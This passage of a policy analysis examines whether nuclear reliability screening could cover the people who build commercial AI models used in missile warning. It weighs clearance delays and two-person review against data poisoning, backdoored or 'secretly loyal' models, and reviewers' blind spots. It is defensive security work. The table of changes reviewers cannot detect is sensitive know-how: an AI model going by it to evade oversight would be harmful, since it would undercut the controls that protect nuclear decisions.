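PRP terms may not cover a researcher who helped train a general base model but never worked on the military version, because the military may have bought the model on ordinary commercial terms or downloaded it for free. Under DFARS's *Contract clause*, contracting officers may not put even the drug-free workforce clause into contracts for commercial products and services. If the supplier never agreed to PRP terms, the government has no basis for asking the supplier's staff to sign a medical release.

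The department needs no new authority if the supplier agrees to train a special version of its model under a nuclear contract, because the people on that project become contractor staff. If the supplier refuses, the department can buy from someone else. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, it can also exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk of sabotage, but that power doesn't let officials screen the people who made the product.

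Covering the supplier's ordinary staff would take an act of Congress, like the laws on reactors and dangerous pathogens. The law would have to define which base models it covered, choose an agency to run the program, authorize criminal-record checks, and provide some kind of appeal. It would also need a trigger other than a model's use in nuclear systems, because suppliers often don't know who uses their models, and by the time they found out, the training would be over.

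Telling suppliers could even do harm by ruling out a blind buy, in which the supplier doesn't know who the customer is. A company whose researchers had to enroll in a nuclear reliability program would know.

Such a law would also be harder to defend under the Constitution than a contract requirement. The government would be regulating private companies instead of managing its own work, so *Nelson* would help it less. *Skinner* allows the government to require drug tests in private industry, but that ruling relied on an immediate danger to life. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test, because the state hadn't shown a real need for it. A researcher who has no clearance and works several steps away from any weapon would have a good argument against testing under that case. Identity and criminal-record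 checks would be much easier to defend than medical reviews and urine tests.

Even a law that survived a court challenge would not reach many of the people who work on these models. Large suppliers train models with staff in several countries and often buy labeled data from abroad. An American agency could require a company to keep unscreened people away from a covered model, but it couldn't investigate a labeler in Nairobi or a researcher in London as it would someone in Virginia. A citizenship rule like the PRP's would be more drastic, because it would remove a large part of the teams that build these models.

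## Degrees of coverage: whom to certify and what to control by other means

The government has almost no legal means of certifying the ordinary staff of a commercial AI supplier. This matters because the military increasingly buys its models instead of building them.

### How commercial models reach classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military AI tools, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 the War Department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." According to Breaking Defense (2026), these networks handle secret data and the most highly classified systems. The announcement doesn't mention nuclear command and control, but a nuclear program office that wanted a base model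 would probably start with one already on these networks.

Company staff can keep changing a system after the military starts using it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that runs only in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates and can update, with cleared OpenAI engineers helping the government. By contrast, Charlie Bullock of LawAI reads Google's terms as obliging the company to remove safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). If a nuclear system depended on either company's model, the people making these changes would closely resemble technicians who modify a weapon component already in service.

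The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract records that the outlet sued to obtain. One amendment lets OpenAI post engineers to combatant commands, one of which, Strategic Command, directs the nuclear forces. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits what those engineers may change. The contracts also let the companies receive the military's benchmark datasets. Benchmarks help a company improve its model, but they also show trainers what a test might contain. Checkers in NSCCA, the Air Force's strictest software review, keep their tests secret to prevent this.

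The military also seems to want versions built specially for it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a contract document that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A special version makes certification easier, because a known group of people works on it, but it rules out a blind buy.

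The Pentagon can replace an AI supplier faster than it can clear an engineer. It broke with Anthropic in late February 2026 after the company insisted on limits for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the affected classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael wants several suppliers at once because the leading model changes every month or even every week. Each new supplier would bring another team to certify.

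### How long clearances take

A contractor employee's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, according to recent ClearanceJobs figures. The government spends 20 of those days starting the case, 97 investigating and 126 deciding. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days. A newly hired model trainer with no clearance would wait about eight months to qualify for a critical PRP position, and the program office might have switched models by then.

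Reported government-wide times are shorter. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that investigations for the highest-risk cases take 60 days, down from 157, but this counts only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Government-wide averages also include many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out, so the 243-day figure is a better guide for AI contractors. That figure could rise, since pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter.

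About 80 percent of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That shortcut wouldn't help a first-time applicant for the PRP, whose interim certification has to rest on an older investigation. But someone who already has a clearance can move between organizations within the department in about two days. A program that needs six trainers can probably find enough people with clearances, but one that needs several hundred can't.

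The Defense Innovation Unit is also trying to speed up the facility clearances that let startups handle classified work. In *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026), an official of the agency that grants these clearances says companies now get them five to six times faster. Engineers at these companies still need individual clearances.

### Whether AI staff would do nuclear work

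In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

The protests of 2026 have been smaller and less successful. Close to 600 Google employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the company's classified deal with the Pentagon (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Google kept the deal, and workers at its DeepMind laboratory in Britain then began trying to unionize (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist there, left and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over Google's military work for the United States and Israel (Biddle, *Google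 DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

Most of these objections concern autonomous weapons and surveillance, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear work. A thousand signatures is also a small share of Google's staff. From this record, I think enough engineers would probably accept certification to staff a small cleared team, but a rule that enrolled everyone at a supplier would provoke strong opposition. Such a rule would cover people like Liguori, who worked on electricity grids and couldn't qualify for the PRP anyway because she was an Italian living in London.

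Certification would also force companies to be more open with their staff, because engineers asked to consent to a medical review for nuclear duty would learn that they have such a duty. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal.

### How many people work on a base model

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models credits more than 3,000 people, and Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500. Many of them managed, tested or advised, and could not have altered the training data. But author lists usually leave out the contract workers who write and rate examples. Probably hundreds of people at a large company could alter the data, code or weights, though companies rarely publish the number.

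### When a watched person doesn't have access

Officials could certify fewer people by relying on the PRP manual's exemption for people under observation. The two-person concept uses a similar test. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires both members of a team to hold PRP certification, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." Someone who doesn't qualify may enter the area only when escorted by a two-person team.

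The equivalent area for a model is the storage and computers that hold the official data, code and weights. Software can block any change there until a second person approves it. The reviewer doesn't have to be as quick as a weapons technician, because a proposed change has no effect until it is approved. But the reviewer still has to recognize a bad change, and some are much easier to recognize than others.

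| Change | Could a certified reviewer detect a bad one? |
|---|---|
| A line of training code | Usually, because the reviewer can read it |
| The settings of a training run | Usually, if the project agreed on them beforehand |
| A replaced weights file | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files |
| One label | Yes, if there is an independent record of the launch |
| A few hundred edited or added examples | Doubtful, because each can look reasonable on its own |
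| Examples left out | Only with a separate list of what the set should contain |
| The random numbers used in training | No, unless the reviewer supplies them |

The exemption therefore works fairly well for engineers who write code and install software. It works badly for data curators, whose individual changes can all look harmless, so officials should be quicker to certify a curator than a programmer, even though the programmer usually has the more senior job.

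Officials could test the reviewers by secretly planting faults in copies of the data. If the reviewers caught all 30 planted faults, officials could be about 95 percent confident that the reviewers miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind, though a saboteur might choose another kind.

Review also takes staff. Suppose twelve engineers each work eight hours a day on changes, and reviewing a change takes a quarter as long as making it. The project would need 24 hours of review a day, which is three full-time certified reviewers, or six if two people had to approve every change. With two approvals, officials would certify six people instead of twelve, but the project would employ eighteen.

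The Air Force's rules for tamper seals bar the people who install the seals from also storing and accounting for them. Likewise, developers shouldn't control the log that records their changes, and whoever grants permission to enter the system shouldn't also approve work inside it.

### Five ways to reduce the risk

*Certifying everyone in the development chain* would extend PRP screening to every curator, labeler and trainer, including the supplier's. It might identify people with addictions or debts, but it wouldn't identify a careful saboteur or prevent honest mistakes, and no certifying official could really know hundreds of people at a supplier. It also wouldn't cover strangers whose poisoned web pages end up in a base model's training text. The cost would be enormous, and it would probably violate the rule that keeps PRP positions to a minimum.

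*The program could certify only the people who can change the data, weights or tests of the nuclear version.* This would focus on those with the best opportunity to do harm, and a certifying official could know them all personally. The main drawback is that it ignores the base model. It also depends on an accurate list of who can change what, including supplier staff who update filters on the live system. The cost would be modest if the program can hire people who already have clearances.

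One option is to require two people to approve every change and to keep a log that nobody can edit. If the software enforced the approval rule, an unauthorized edit like the one to xAI's Grok prompt would fail. A thief with one stolen account would need a second, and a careless engineer couldn't skip a step unnoticed. These controls do little against subtle changes to data or two people working together. They take staff time on every change, but they apply equally to non-citizens and people without clearances.

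A certified independent team could retrain and test the model. This would take away most of a dishonest trainer's power, and the team may also find honest mistakes, which certification almost never reveals. It would not remove faults hidden in the training data or in any commercial base model.

Supplier terms make independent testing harder. A team can't take away and examine a model that its supplier offers only through the cloud, and the supplier may update the filters the day after the test. In a similar case, the Department of the Air Force accepts the National Security Agency's certification of software only if details such as the processors, operating systems and compilers remain identical. Commercial clouds change these routinely. An independent team would need a frozen copy of the model on government computers, and a supplier might charge heavily for that or refuse.

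Keeping learned components away from critical functions limits the damage from sabotage, account theft, carelessness and honest error, because it doesn't depend on finding the fault. The drawback is losing whatever the model does better than older software. For a warning system, that could mean more false missile tracks.

As a middle course, a program could let a model add alerts but never remove one that the existing software raised. A saboteur could then use the model to invent a launch but not to hide one. Letting the model only remove alerts would have the opposite effect. Software meant to cut false tracks has to remove some, so its designers would need a second sensor to confirm that each removed track was false. The Federation of American Scientists recommends stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation, and a model that can remove an alert without confirmation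 seems to fit that description.

### What AI companies and security researchers propose

AI companies' insider controls have mostly been meant to prevent model theft. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to require two people to authorize access to the weights of its most capable models, but said its new safeguards weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Congress has a similar concern. According to ClearanceJobs, the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an AI security playbook that covers the protection of weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, and is meant to prevent theft, espionage and misuse by adversaries.

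Measures that protect weights from theft only partly protect against sabotage, because a saboteur can change the data or code that shapes the weights without reading them. A company could lock up its finished weights very well and still let hundreds of people add training examples. The natural extension is to require two people for changes to the official data and code, as well as for reading the weights.

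Researchers at Forethought dealt more directly with sabotage in a 2025 report on how small groups could use AI to seize power. They warned that insiders could make a model secretly loyal to them while it seemed to serve everyone else, and proposed that developers audit models for such loyalties. The audits are a good idea, but backdoor scanners have a poor record.

OpenAI proposes to keep its own cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in classified deployments, where they would help check that the military respects the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. They could also find technical faults, but the published terms don't specify who would monitor the engineers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.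 Her criticism applies even more to reports about insiders, because a company that reported a saboteur on its staff might lose the contract.

### A hypothetical warning classifier

Suppose the Space Force hires a contractor to build a classifier that sorts infrared detections from satellites into missiles and false alarms. The contractor starts with a commercial base model and fine-tunes it on recordings of launches. Suppose also that officials have changed the rules so that the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers warning software. The numbers of people in this hypothetical example are assumptions.

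| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Supplier: collect and curate the base model's data | 150 |
| Supplier: write the training code and run the training | 200 |
| Supplier: later training, filters and testing | 250 |
| Supplier: outside labelers | 1,000 |
| Contractor: collect and simulate launch recordings | 6 |
| Contractor: label the recordings | 20 |
| Contractor: curate the training set | 4 |
| Contractor: fine-tune the model | 4 |
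| Contractor: maintain the training code | 3 |
| Contractor: test the model | 5 |
| Contractor: package and install it | 8 |
| Total | 1,650 |

The supplier accounts for 1,600 of these people and the contractor for 50. Here is what each arrangement would do:

| Arrangement | People certified | What remains upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Certify everyone | 1,650 | Public web text, and any saboteur who passes the screening |
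| Certify those who can change the nuclear version | 22 | All 1,600 supplier staff and labelers |
| Two-person review with logged changes | 6 to 14 | All 1,600 |
| Independent retraining and testing | 6 | All 1,600, less any faults the tests find |
| Keep the model away from critical functions | 0 | All 1,600, but none could hide or invent an attack through the model alone |

Certifying everyone would be close to impossible. If a tenth of the staff left each year and every replacement needed a first Top Secret clearance, each year's replacements would wait a combined 110 years. Most could do other work while they waited, but the supplier would probably sell its model to another customer instead.

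The 22 people in the next row are the contractor's collectors, curators, trainers, code maintainers and testers. The row excludes the 20 labelers because two of them label each recording independently and a certified curator compares the results. It also excludes the eight installers because a certified tester can check the fingerprint of the weights after installation.

Under two-person review, the project would appoint six certified reviewers from those 22, two each for data, training and tests. The other 16 would count as under observation. If the data reviewers were bad at spotting altered examples, officials would have to certify all ten collectors and curators, bringing the number certified to 14.

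The independent team has two people to audit the data, two to retrain the model and two to test it, all in addition to the original 50. I would not rely on them alone, because an audit might miss subtle changes to the data. Certifying the ten collectors and curators as well would bring the number certified to 16, which is fewer than the 22, and would cover the contractor's work considerably better.

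These measures do little to reduce the risk from the supplier. The 1,600 people there are not equally dangerous, because someone who has never heard of the project would struggle to design a fault that appears only in infrared recordings of a certain missile. But the government has announced which companies supply its classified networks, so their employees can at least guess that their work might be used in such a project.

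The contractor could remove most of that exposure by not using a commercial base model, which would take 1,600 people out of the chain without certifying any of them. A classifier that works from an object's speed, shape and altitude may not need one. The contractor could train a small model from scratch on launch recordings, and the independent team could then repeat the entire training. The small model might be less accurate, particularly if there are few recordings, and it would still depend on software libraries that outsiders wrote.

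If the task needs a base model, the contractor could build two classifiers on models from different suppliers and send any disagreement to a human operator. The Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers makes this easier than it was a year ago. To hide a launch, a saboteur at one supplier would then also have to compromise the other supplier's model. But both suppliers probably trained on much of the same public web text, so someone who poisoned that text could affect both models.
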